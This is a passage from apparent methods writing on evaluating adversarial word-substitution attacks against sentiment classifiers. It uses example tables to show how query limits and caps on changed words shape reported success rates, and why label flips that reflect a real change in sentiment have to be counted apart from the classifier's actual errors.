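| 200 | 48% | 55% |
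| 400 | 49% | 75% |

Model B looks more robust with a limit of 100 queries, but model A does with 400. The curve for A has almost levelled off, so extra queries are unlikely to raise this attack's success rate much. The curve for B is still rising, so 75% is a lower limit on the success rate the attack could achieve. A defence that only delays the attacker, as in Tamber and colleagues' experiment, moves the curve to the right without lowering its final level.

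A single run at the highest query limit can give the success rate at every lower limit, as long as the attack proceeds the same way whatever the limit is. The experimenter only has to log the query at which each label flipped. The same method works for limits on the share of words changed, but it gives only a minimum success rate for each lower limit, because an attack run under that limit might have found a shorter edit. A new similarity threshold requires a new run because it changes which replacements the attack can use from the start.

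When the budget limits changes to the text, the curve should show valid successes as well as flips. The next table extends the example of 100 correctly classified reviews, 40 of which had their labels flipped at a cap of 20%.

| Cap on words changed | Flips | Sentiment really changed | Valid successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 24 | 4 | 20 |
| 20% | 40 | 14 | 26 |
| 40% | 62 | 33 | 29 |

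Raising the cap from 20% to 40% adds 22 flips, but only three of them are errors by the classifier. Reporting only the 62% figure would overstate the valid rate by more than a factor of two, and reporting only the 10% figure would miss most of the classifier's real mistakes.
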